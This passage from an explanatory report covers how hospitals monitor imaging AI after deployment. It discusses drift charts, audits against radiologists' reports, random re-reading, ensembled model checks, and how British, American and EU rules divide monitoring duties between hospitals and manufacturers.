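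*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can conceal a decline in some groups of patients, and that such declines are hard to track because diagnoses are lacking after deployment. Kundu (2025) compared the performance of mammography models by age, race, breast density and type of scan, and used CUSUM to monitor for drift.

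Splitting the data makes each chart less sensitive. If a scanner supplies a quarter of the exams, its daily average varies about twice as much as the hospital's. A shift of 1σ on the hospital's chart is 0.5σ on the scanner's, and CUSUM takes about 27 days to detect it instead of eight. More charts also mean more false alarms. If 20 independent charts each give a false alarm every 168 days, staff would have one to investigate about every eight days.

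Separate charts are still worthwhile when a change affects only one scanner. If that scanner supplied a quarter of the hospital's exams, a shift of 1σ on its own chart would be only 0.5σ on the hospital's chart. A screening service like Aberdeen's that charted each X-ray unit separately could see each jump in recalls soon after the software update that caused it.

### Alarms about harmless changes

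A monitor can correctly detect a change that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a model calculates its score by adding two internal features, a and b. If a new scanner raises a by 3 and lowers b by 3, a monitor that tracks the features can detect the change even though the score stays the same.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created changes of this kind in two public chest X-ray models. They altered each model's 1,024 internal features in ways that left all 18 outputs the same apart from tiny rounding errors. A monitor based on the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one based on the outputs raised none.

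The team then altered the images with blur, noise, rotation and seven other kinds of alteration, each at three strengths. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The team measured the damage to the model's predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer. The change in the model's average predicted probability best predicted this damage. The feature monitor predicted it no better than assuming that every alteration did average damage.

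These results support the objection to alarms based only on images, but they do not show that monitoring outputs is enough. When the researchers measured damage by the fall in AUC, one of the feature measures predicted it best, and the average probability predicted it less accurately than simply assuming average damage.

Feature monitors can also miss changes that matter. The team deliberately shifted the outputs of two other networks. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, which had worsened the Brier score, but the feature monitor detected none.

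The changes were artificial, and the two original models had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the team's target of 0.75. But the other two networks exceeded that target, and the feature monitor again responded to changes that left the outputs intact. The basic objection therefore holds, but the experiment does not show how many alarms in a working hospital would be harmless.

Kore and colleagues would treat a drift alarm as a reason to retest the model, not as proof that it has failed. Badea and colleagues suggest matching the response to the type of alarm. A change in the features could prompt staff to look for a new scanner or protocol. Evidence that the model is causing harm could justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version. This makes harmless drift less disruptive, because staff respond to an alarm about the images by checking the scanner records rather than withdrawing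 the model.

### Allowing for a change in patients

Some alarms are needless because the patients have changed in a way that should change the model's results. For example, a model that detects enlarged hearts should flag more exams after a hospital opens a clinic for older people.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses a version of CUSUM that allows for this. A statistical model, fitted to baseline exams, predicts the probability p that the AI will flag a patient, using information such as age and sex. The chart then compares each result with that prediction. To detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result, it adds these amounts to the sum:

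positive result: ln[2 / (1 + p)]

negative result: −ln(1 + p)

A positive result adds about 0.60 for a young patient with p = 0.1 but only 0.29 for an older patient with p = 0.5. An influx of older patients therefore does not trigger an alarm as long as the AI flags them about as often as expected. A second chart tests for a halving of the odds.

The adjustment could hide a real problem if the AI is less accurate in older patients. The results would match the predictions while the total number of errors grew. A hospital could keep an ordinary chart of the patients' ages alongside the adjusted one.

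### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

When an alarm sounds, staff want to know what has changed and whether the model is still accurate. Roschewitz and colleagues' method addresses the first question by distinguishing a change in prevalence from a change in the images. Other methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays for nodules. It flags 100 exams, with an average probability of 0.60, and leaves 900 unflagged, with an average of 0.02. If the probabilities are right, about 60 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others have a nodule. The model would then have found about 60 of the 78 patients with nodules, an estimated sensitivity of 77%.

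More elaborate methods can estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. Badea and colleagues describe one that Flühmann and colleagues developed for chest X-rays, and warn that such estimates can fail when drift changes the errors but not the signal used to predict them. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict where the first will make mistakes, then track how many exams have a high predicted error. When Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method, their error predictor explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in the errors, but they do not consider this a fair test of the original.

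Drift can also distort the probabilities that an estimate depends on. Suppose a new scanner blurs small nodules, but 78 of the next 1,000 patients still have one. The model now flags only 90 exams, again with an average probability of 0.60, and finds 54 of the nodules. Because the blurred nodules look like healthy lung, the average probability for the other 910 exams falls to 0.01, which implies only nine misses. The estimated sensitivity rises to 86%, although the true figure has fallen to 69%.

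## How do hospitals audit the results a model produces?

An accuracy estimate based on a model's own scores can rise while the model's real accuracy falls, so a hospital has to check the results against something outside the model. Before using the model, staff can test it on past exams with known diagnoses. Once it is in use, they can track its positive results, compare its answers with radiologists' reports, ask experts to re-read a sample of exams, or run other models on the same images. The cheapest checks miss errors that the radiologist and the model both make.

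### Testing the model on past exams

In local acceptance testing, a hospital runs the model on its own past exams and compares the results with the developer's figures. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a small test can expose serious problems. The team worked at Trillium Health Partners in Ontario, which was considering a model to move abnormal chest X-rays ahead of normal ones in the queue. The developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%.

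The test used 410 X-rays, about 1% of the 40,000 that the hospital group takes each year. The most recent 250 represented everyday work, and the team picked the other 160 to be difficult. Some of these were of poor quality, others showed critical or unusual findings, and another 40 showed a pneumothorax, half of them with a chest tube. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a model may learn to recognise the tube instead of the trapped air.

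On the 250 everyday X-rays, sensitivity was only 75.2% and specificity 82.9%. Sensitivity fell to between 50% and 52.5% for critical, unusual and solitary findings. The model also missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can indicate a surgical emergency. Three other models, trained on public collections, missed it too.

Part of the gap may arise because the software looked for 10 kinds of finding in the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest, whereas the hospital counted any abnormality. The groups of difficult X-rays were also small. With 20 unusual findings, a measured sensitivity of 50% is compatible with a true value between about 27% and 73%.

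A hospital can keep a test set of old images and run the model on it again whenever the supplier updates the model. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an audit of two versions of a lung-nodule tool on the same CT scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients. But a test set of old images can't show how the model will perform on images from a new scanner.

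### Running the model unseen

A silent trial, or "shadow mode", tests whether the right images reach the model, which a test on past exams does not. The model receives new exams through the normal routing system, but the people treating the patients do not see its results. The London trial of Google's breast-screening AI revealed unsuitable thresholds this way within about two weeks.

The radiologists' reports remain independent during a silent trial, which makes it a good time to measure what the AI could add. In the Royal College's example, staff compare each AI result for pneumothorax with the report, and an expert settles the disagreements. They then calculate the enhanced detection rate:

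enhanced detection rate = cases the AI found but the report missed / all confirmed cases

If the audit confirms 40 cases and the AI found three that the reports had missed, the rate is 7.5%.

According to Cook and colleagues, the team at Mayo Clinic first checks that the routing rules select the required series and that results arrive quickly enough. Volunteer radiologists then try the model in their normal work. If the trial goes well, the model usually becomes available at one site before others. But a trial lasting a few weeks tests the model only on the scanners, protocols and patients seen in that time.

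### Tracking positive results by scanner and site

Once a model is in use, the easiest result for hospitals to track is the share of exams it marks as positive. With a separate control chart for each scanner, they can trace a change to one machine.

Comparing the share of exams flagged on each scanner with that scanner's own past is more reliable than comparing one site with another, because the share of patients with disease can differ between sites. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, put the share of head CTs with bleeding at Stanford at roughly 30% in emergency care, 15% for inpatients and 5% for outpatients. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in all three groups would flag about 31%, 18% and 9% of exams. Staff who saw only these percentages might wrongly suspect a fault.

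Tracking a tool's positive rate misses errors that cancel out. If the tool starts missing 10 bleeds a month and flagging 10 more healthy patients, the rate does not change. Tracking many findings also produces alarms by chance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* charted every finding from two commercial chest X-ray tools at one British hospital organisation and detected drift in four. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of charts, so some of the four detections may have been false alarms.

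### Comparing results with radiologists' reports

A radiologist's report can stand in for the true diagnosis, but reports are free text, so a search for "pneumothorax" also finds "no pneumothorax". Many audits now use large language models to extract the findings.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) studied 332,809 head CT exams from 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc, a commercial bleed detector, had flagged 13,569 of them. ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* gives its accuracy as 0.995 when the team checked it against radiologists, or about one error in 200 reports. ChatGPT had missed a bleed that the radiologist described outside the report's summary, or "Impression" section.

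Hospitals can also use smaller models for this work without sending reports outside the hospital. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) used a locally run model, Llama3 8B, to check two commercial tools on 23,603 exams for blood clots in the lungs or bleeding in the head. The model made no errors about clots on 500 reports that people had labelled. But *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) applied nine language models to 29,766 head CT reports, and the best AUC was only 0.78. The studies are not directly comparable, but a hospital should test a language model on its own reports before relying on it.

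Even a perfect reading of the report repeats the radiologist's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head CTs show a bleed and the AI finds 90 of them, a true sensitivity of 90%. The audit treats the report as correct:

| | Radiologists read independently | Radiologists rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the bleed | 88 | 88 |
| Only the radiologist finds it | 6 | 2 |
| Only the AI finds it | 2 | 2 |
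| Both miss it | 4 | 8 |
| Sensitivity according to the audit | 88 of 94 (94%) | 88 of 90 (98%) |

When an audit reviews only the exams on which the AI and the radiologist disagree, the expert reviewer will confirm the bleeds that only the AI found. Nobody reviews the bleeds that both missed, because the audit counts them as correct negatives. If radiologists rely on the AI and miss the bleeds it misses, its measured sensitivity therefore rises even though patients are worse off.

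Rising agreement between readers and a model can be a warning sign. In the FAMOS study, four readers at each of two hospital organisations accepted or rejected AI results over 10 sessions. The fitted agreement rate rose from about 71% to 83% at one organisation but did not rise at the other. Without ground truth, the study could not show whether the readers had learned to trust a good tool or had stopped checking it carefully.

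Falling agreement is easier to act on. The Royal College suggests a targeted review if disagreement about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. With 100 exams in each cycle, a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, but with 500 it would be very unlikely.

### How Assess-AI compares hospitals

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that automates report comparison and lets hospitals see how their results differ from those elsewhere. ACR (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including detecting pneumothorax, neck fractures and bleeding in the head.

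ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) specifies the data that participating hospitals send. Each AI result must identify the exam, the finding, the product and its software version, and the date the model ran. The hospital also sends the final report and image metadata. The metadata can include the scanner model and software version, slice thickness, reconstruction kernel, view position and contrast agent, but most of these fields are optional.

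ACR Connect, software at the hospital, replaces patient and exam numbers with codes and removes identifying details from the report. The registry then prompts a language model to answer "positive" or "negative" to a question about the report, such as whether the radiologist reports a bleed. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry compares this answer with the AI's result and calculates concordance, the share of exams on which they agree.

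Each month, a dashboard shows the hospital's concordance beside the national rate for the same use and algorithm, with a 95% confidence interval. ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) explains that staff can download the discordant cases and match their codes to patients inside the hospital's own network. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a companion program, the Forensics App, that shows staff the images, the report and the AI result together. Staff can also filter the results by scanner and software version, which might reveal that concordance fell after an update.

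High concordance can be misleading when disease is rare. If radiologists report a bleed in 5% of head CTs, a broken model that never flags anything will agree with 95% of the reports. Staff therefore need to check the exams with positive reports separately. The national comparison may also not reveal a fault that affects every user of a product, because the fault lowers the national rate along with the hospital's.

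Concordance can also hide a misrouted exam. Suppose a neck CT reaches a bleed detector, which returns "no bleed". The radiologist's report on the neck does not mention bleeding in the brain, so the language model labels the report "negative", which matches the detector's result. The metadata may not reveal the error either, because the registry's software treats a missing or empty contrast field as meaning that the patient had no contrast dye.

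### Reviewing a random sample

An expert who re-reads exams without seeing the AI result or the original report can find errors that appear in both. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this approach for AI that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, where there is no human report for comparison. Radiologists would read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had classified as normal.

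The drawback is the number of exams needed to find rare errors. If a share p of exams contains an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n exams is:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1.2% of exams are mislabelled, which was the rate of unsuitable scans in the Boston study, a review of 100 exams has a 30% chance (0.988¹⁰⁰) of finding no mislabelled exams. Staff would need to review about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 100 exams does not rule out an error rate of nearly 3%, which would be almost 300 exams a week at Mayo's volume.

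Targeted samples require less work than random ones when staff know where to look. If a new preset mislabels 12% of the exams from one scanner, a sample of 20 exams from that scanner has a 92% chance of including at least one mislabelled exam. A random sample of 20 from the whole hospital could easily include none from that scanner.

Missed disease can be even rarer. In the earlier example of a chest X-ray model, one in 680 "no finding" results was wrong when 1% of patients had the disease. A radiologist who re-read 500 of those results would have about a 48% chance of finding no missed cases.

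Measuring sensitivity is slower because only patients with the disease count. For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error d, the number of true cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 138 cases. A breast-screening programme that finds 150 cancers a year would need 11 months to collect them. An estimate to within 2 points would take 864 cases and nearly six years, and the model or the scanners would probably have changed by then.

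A jump in the recall rate can be detected much sooner. Assuming eight cancers per 1,000 screens, the same programme examines about 1,560 women a month. If the AI normally recalls 10% of them, it recalls about 156 a month, and chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 12. A rise to 13% would mean about 203 recalls, roughly four standard deviations above normal. One month of data can be enough to show that the AI is recalling more women, but not whether it is finding more cancers.

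### Comparing the AI with other models

Other models can check each result while the radiologist is still reading the exam. Fang and colleagues trained five networks to detect bleeding and ran them alongside an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 head CTs. Their method, called ensembled monitoring, compares only the final outputs, so it works with commercial products whose internal calculations the hospital cannot see.

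| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Disagreement from at least one of the five networks flagged 454 of the tool's 592 errors (77%), but also 848 correct results. The tool was right 91% of the time when all five networks agreed with it, compared with 65% otherwise.

In the other 138 cases, all five networks made the same error as the tool. The paper divides these into 21 "positive" and 117 "negative" cases but doesn't make clear whether the labels describe the patients or the tool's answers. Only the tool's answers would fit the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper. If that reading is right, 117 of the shared errors were missed bleeds, which are the errors a radiologist would most need help to find.

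To limit false alarms, the team proposed warning radiologists about a "no bleed" result only if all five networks detected a bleed. When 30% of patients had a bleed, the false-alarm rate was 1.1%, and correcting the flagged errors would have improved accuracy by 3.4%. At 5% prevalence, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% and the improvement was 0.41%. The method worked better for the tool's positive results, where at 5% prevalence it would have improved accuracy by 38% with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%.

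The hospital also has to build the other networks. Fang and colleagues trained theirs on 18,370 exams, although the benefit of more data began to level off at around 10,000. The method offers limited protection against a wrong exam. If a neck CT reaches six bleed detectors, all six will return an answer, and the answers may well agree on "no bleed".

### What happens after an alarm

Staff first have to decide whether to keep using the model while they investigate. The Royal College lists extra monitoring, additional sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses. Staff can suspend the model on just one scanner if the others look normal. The hospital can also hide the model's results but leave it running, so that staff can keep collecting evidence. The decision depends partly on how the hospital uses the AI. Pausing a tool that only reorders the worklist may delay some urgent exams,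 but if the AI replaces a reader, somebody has to take over the reading during the pause.

Some problems need a change to the workflow. In an illustrative case from the Royal College, a child with bleeding in the brain waited hours for a report because the hospital's triage tool was not designed for children. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but assumed the AI would mark the scan as urgent. The department kept the tool for adults and moved every child's head CT to the top of the list.

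The next task is to find out whether the model is at fault or is receiving the wrong images. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) recommends a root-cause analysis that separates a decline in the algorithm from faults in the data or the connections between systems. A hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Open a sample of the affected exams and check that each shows the right body part, view and series. Wrong images point to a label or routing fault.
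2. Rerun the saved test set. If the answers differ from last time, somebody has changed the model, its threshold or the software around it.
3. If the exams are right and the test answers have not changed, compare results by scanner, software version, protocol and patient group. The cause is probably a change in the new images or the patients.

A user can also cause an unexpected change in the audit data. At Mayo, the number of times radiologists accepted or rejected results from a body-composition model jumped unexpectedly because one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney-stone model, had been responding to both. The team improved its training material and did not need to change the model.

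Finally, the hospital has to find the patients whose results may have been wrong. Suppose a technologist changes a preset on 3 March, and staff discover on 14 April that the model has been analysing the wrong series from that scanner. At 40 exams a day, about 1,680 exams are affected. Staff can rerun the model on the correct series and send radiologists the exams whose results change, starting with those that change from "no finding" to a suspected disease. Staff can't exclude a patient just because the original report was normal, since the radiologist may have relied on the model's false "no finding".

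This search requires a record of which series the model analysed, which version ran and what result it gave. In the FAMOS study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost part of one site's data because they extracted it too late. With the same limit, the hospital in this example would already have lost the results from the first 12 days.

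## Who is responsible for running these checks?

Manufacturers have most of the legal duties to monitor imaging AI, but hospitals have much of the information needed to do it. British and EU law requires manufacturers to monitor how their devices perform after sale. The guidance for hospitals is more detailed, but it is voluntary and comes mainly from professional bodies. As of December 2026, the main laws and guidance mostly concern accuracy, and none explicitly requires anyone to check the image itself to confirm that the model received the right exam.

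### Britain

Under the Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance, a department lists its AI devices, decides what to monitor, collects the data and acts when problems arise.

British regulations on medical radiation already require part of the first step. Since 1 October 2024, healthcare providers have had to keep a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. For each product, the register must give the company, the brand name, the current version, and the years in which the department installed the product and that version. The regulations do not cover software for MRI and ultrasound, which do not use ionising radiation, but the College suggests listing it too.

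These entries describe only the AI, so they would include a new version of a lung-nodule tool but not a new version of the CT scanner's software. A department that wants to find the cause of a jump like the one in Aberdeen also has to record changes to its scanners.

For the second step, the College recommends monitoring "people, process and product". Staff check whether everyone uses the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. Ideally, they judge accuracy against a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, but they can use the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging instead. Staff should also compare results across scanners and image-processing software.

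The guidance sets no minimum number of exams or audits. Each department chooses its own sample size, schedule and alarm limits according to the clinical risk. A tool that detects pneumothorax might need regular review, while a lower-risk tool could need much less.

If performance changes, the department contacts the manufacturer, which may have to recalibrate or retrain the model. The department should also report adverse incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. The College's definition of an adverse incident includes any event that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or almost caused an injury. A misrouted exam that led to a wrong diagnosis would therefore qualify even if the patient was not harmed.

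The hospital should name one person to take charge of monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. The manufacturer has a separate legal duty to monitor the device's performance and analyse feedback for as long as the device is in use. An NHS standard for managing the risks of health software requires the hospital to satisfy itself that the manufacturer has a suitable system for this.

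The College provides questions to help with that, such as whether the manufacturer tests the model again when a hospital introduces a new scanner. It also has questions for companies that run AI platforms. When one platform runs models from several suppliers, a hospital may not know which company should produce the monitoring data.

### What the British guidance says about equipment changes

The College asks departments to be especially vigilant after a change to the AI, a scanner or image-processing software. It recommends comparing results from before and after an update, and recalibrating the AI for the new version if necessary. It names protocols among the reasons why performance can change, but doesn't include them in the list of changes that call for extra vigilance.

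The guidance uses the Aberdeen study to illustrate the danger but combines two separate problems. In the guidance, a clinical team saw the recall rate triple to nearly 50% of exams after a software update. In the study, the preset threshold caused the nearly 50% rate, and the update tripled the lower rate that followed recalibration. The researchers also used past exams, so the study does not show that staff would notice such a jump in daily practice.

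### The American practice parameter

The Council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at the college's annual meeting in May (ACR, 2026). A practice parameter is a policy statement on how to provide good care. The ACR wrote this one with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM).

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that each practice should set up a group to oversee its AI, with at least one physician who specialises in diagnostic imaging. Members should be impartial, so a radiologist who asks for a new product should not take part in the decision to buy it. These details come from the text submitted to the Council, which may have amended them.

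Before a product is used more widely, radiologists should test it on local images taken with different protocols and on scanners of different makes and models. The images should vary in quality and, where relevant, include low-dose scans. The practice should agree before the test what performance is good enough, and state the ages of any children included.

The inventory covers much more than the British register, including the intended patients, the local test results, the monitoring data, and the routing rules that determine which exams the model receives. If results suddenly stop arriving, staff can compare the current routing rules with the recorded ones.

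The practice should monitor the AI continuously and report periodically on its accuracy, drift, performance in different patient groups, and whether it follows its routing rules. The practice should also record when radiologists accept or reject the AI's results, and compare its performance with that of other practices through a registry such as Assess-AI.

The practice should decide in advance who can take a product offline. The text suggests considering specific stop rules for children, including one for repeated misrouting of their exams. It does not define "repeated", so each practice has to choose how many misrouted exams trigger the rule.

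Medical physicists help check the model's inputs and assess the effects of new equipment or protocols. IT staff may be responsible for sending images to the model correctly. Technologists who work with the AI should learn what kinds of images it is designed to analyse. One person can do several of these jobs, and a practice can use outside help.

Manufacturers should warn customers before installing a new version. They are also encouraged to show which images the model used, and whether and why it rejected an exam. A radiologist could then see when a bleed detector had analysed the coronal series instead of the axial one.

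### How much legal force the parameter has

The parameter is not a law, and a practice can depart from it for good reason. ACR cautions against using it in lawsuits about a doctor's decisions. But the parameter makes practices and the doctors who use AI ultimately responsible and liable for the care they provide with it.

Courts may still take such documents into account. The parameter cites a 2013 case in which Iowa's Supreme Court refused to treat an earlier ACR standard as a national rule on who could perform certain X-ray procedures. But it also cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a judge wrote in a concurring opinion that published standards can help to establish what a doctor owed a patient. A hospital that ignored the advice on routing could therefore have to explain why, even though the advice is voluntary.

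### Accreditation from 2027

ACR plans to inspect how facilities apply these recommendations. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the organisation announced the programme on 1 December 2026 and will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. The programme will assess governance, security, technical integration, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Facilities will also have to keep an inventory of their AI.

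The programme builds on ARCH-AI, a scheme ACR launched in June 2024. According to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*, the scheme recognises organisations that attest to having suitable procedures. An organisation's own statement is weaker evidence than an outside assessment, especially for faults its staff have not noticed. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported in March 2025 that ACR expected to retire ARCH-AI once formal accreditation was available.

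The pilots could show whether ordinary hospitals can do this work, depending on which sites take part. Pilots at ten large academic hospitals with their own AI teams would give little idea of how a small practice would cope. Assessors may also need to inspect a sample of images from the model's log to check whether a hospital's routing policy works, because the written policy shows only that the hospital has considered the problem.

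### The FDA's position on devices in use

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on the market. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, reports that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. Manufacturers and hospitals must also report certain incidents, but Babic and colleagues judged this reporting system insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices.

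Much of the FDA's other work on monitoring consists of advice, research and consultation. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI in daily use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they detect changes in a model's inputs and outputs. It noted that many devices are tested on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will perform as conditions change. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The agency said the request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

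The FDA has also drafted guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025) describes earlier draft guidance of this kind as setting clear expectations for performance monitoring. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance would contain recommendations, not binding rules.

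Outside help is at an early stage. ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. A few weeks earlier, it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. In August, it asked hospitals and clinicians to report any incident in which AI might have contributed to an error. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them, but reporting is voluntary.

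The FDA also has a research programme on detecting changes in a model's inputs and finding the causes of performance problems (*Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*). It may produce useful tools, but it does not oblige hospitals or manufacturers to use them.

### Planned changes to a model

A manufacturer may need the FDA's permission again to change an AI device after authorisation. A predetermined change control plan removes this need for changes the FDA has reviewed in advance. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

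The manufacturer does not have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some other changes still require one. An approved device must remain safe and effective after the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plan includes performance requirements and labelling or notification requirements. The recommendations on what to put in a plan are not binding.

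Such a plan might, for example, let a manufacturer adjust a decision threshold for new scanner software after a specified test, which would make a repair like the one in Aberdeen faster. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to its own product, so the manufacturer still needs another way to find out when a hospital updates its X-ray machines.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. A hospital that makes a device for its own use under the regulation's exemption must review its experience with the device and correct problems.

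The EU's AI Act will add duties for hospitals that use "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, hospitals do not yet have these duties in December 2026.

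### Checking accuracy or checking the exam

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Closest provision to a check on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| British radiation regulations | Binding on healthcare providers | None in the software register |
| Royal College guidance | Voluntary | Is the AI processing all relevant images? |
| ACR-SIIM parameter | Voluntary | Reports on whether the system follows its routing rules |
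| ACR accreditation | Pilots due in early 2027 | Assessment of technical integration |
| FDA change control plans | Optional for manufacturers | None for individual exams |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Not yet in force for medical devices | Relevant input data, where the hospital controls it |

The Royal College's question works well for finding exams that the model should have received but did not. A department could still answer "yes" if the model also received images that it should not have.

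The American provision is closer, but a system can follow its rules and still send the wrong exam. Suppose a rule selects X-rays labelled "frontal chest", and 20 of the 1,000 images it selects are side views. A compliance report would show 100%, because all 1,000 images had the required label. Somebody would have to look at a sample of the images, or run an image classifier on them, to find the errors.

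In what appears to be an earlier draft, the American College of Radiology listed routing rules in the inventory but did not mention them under monitoring. The version submitted to the Council included the reports on whether routing rules are followed and the suggested stop rule for misrouted children's exams.

The European wording could cover a wrong exam most directly, since a knee X-ray is not relevant input for a chest model. But the Act does not specify how a hospital should check its inputs. A hospital might argue that metadata rules are enough, while a regulator might expect the hospital to inspect some images too.

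### Who is best placed to do the work?

The case for giving hospitals the main responsibility is that they control the scanners, presets and routing rules, and hold the reports and biopsy results needed to measure accuracy. *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI* argues that regulatory clearance does not guarantee that AI will keep performing well, so healthcare organisations must check it in their own settings.

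Many hospitals may not be equipped to run these checks. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that not every NHS organisation has software to combine data or search reports automatically. It recommends smaller manual audits until they do, and accepts that monitoring should not cancel out the time AI saves. Small audits can reveal gross errors but are likely to miss rare ones.

The case for giving manufacturers more of the work is that they know how they built the model and which scanners they tested it on. They can also compare problems across customers. If five hospitals report a jump in positive results after the same scanner update, the manufacturer may recognise the pattern before any one hospital does. In Aberdeen, the researchers depended on the manufacturer to calculate the new thresholds.

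Manufacturers may not know that a hospital has renamed a series or changed a protocol, and they may never learn whether a patient had cancer. The Royal College notes that privacy and access restrictions can also prevent suppliers from getting information such as patients' ethnicity. Hospitals, in turn, often cannot get basic facts from manufacturers. The College says that for 41% of devices, it is unclear whether they are suitable for children, so it tells hospitals to get written confirmation of which patients and uses the supplier validated the model for.

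Companies and regulators also disagree about how much monitoring to require. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new content such as text, and asked for comments on monitoring them. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents healthcare providers as well as companies that would bear some of the costs, and it wants the rules to be workable in a busy clinic. These comments concern generative AI, so they are only indirect evidence of what makers of ordinary image classifiers would accept.

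Small hospitals could collect enough cases sooner by sharing data. A hospital with 10 confirmed brain bleeds a month would need 14 months to collect the 138 cases in the earlier sensitivity example, whereas 10 such hospitals using the same tool could do it in about six weeks. A fault at one hospital could still be missed in the combined result, so each would have to keep checking its own routing and scanner changes.

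Hospitals, scanner manufacturers and AI manufacturers need to agree on their tasks beforehand because each may lack information the others have. When a scanner's software is updated, for example, the scanner's manufacturer knows what the update changes but may not know which AI the hospital uses. The AI's manufacturer knows which scanner versions it has tested but not when the hospital installs a new one. The hospital's contract could require the AI manufacturer to supply a list of tested versions and respond quickly to questions about new ones. In return, the hospital would report updates before installing them and send back any results that looked wrong.

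The agreement should also cover what happens while the two sides are investigating. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. If only the manufacturer can switch off a model, a hospital that discovers a fault on a Friday evening may have to keep receiving wrong results until Monday.
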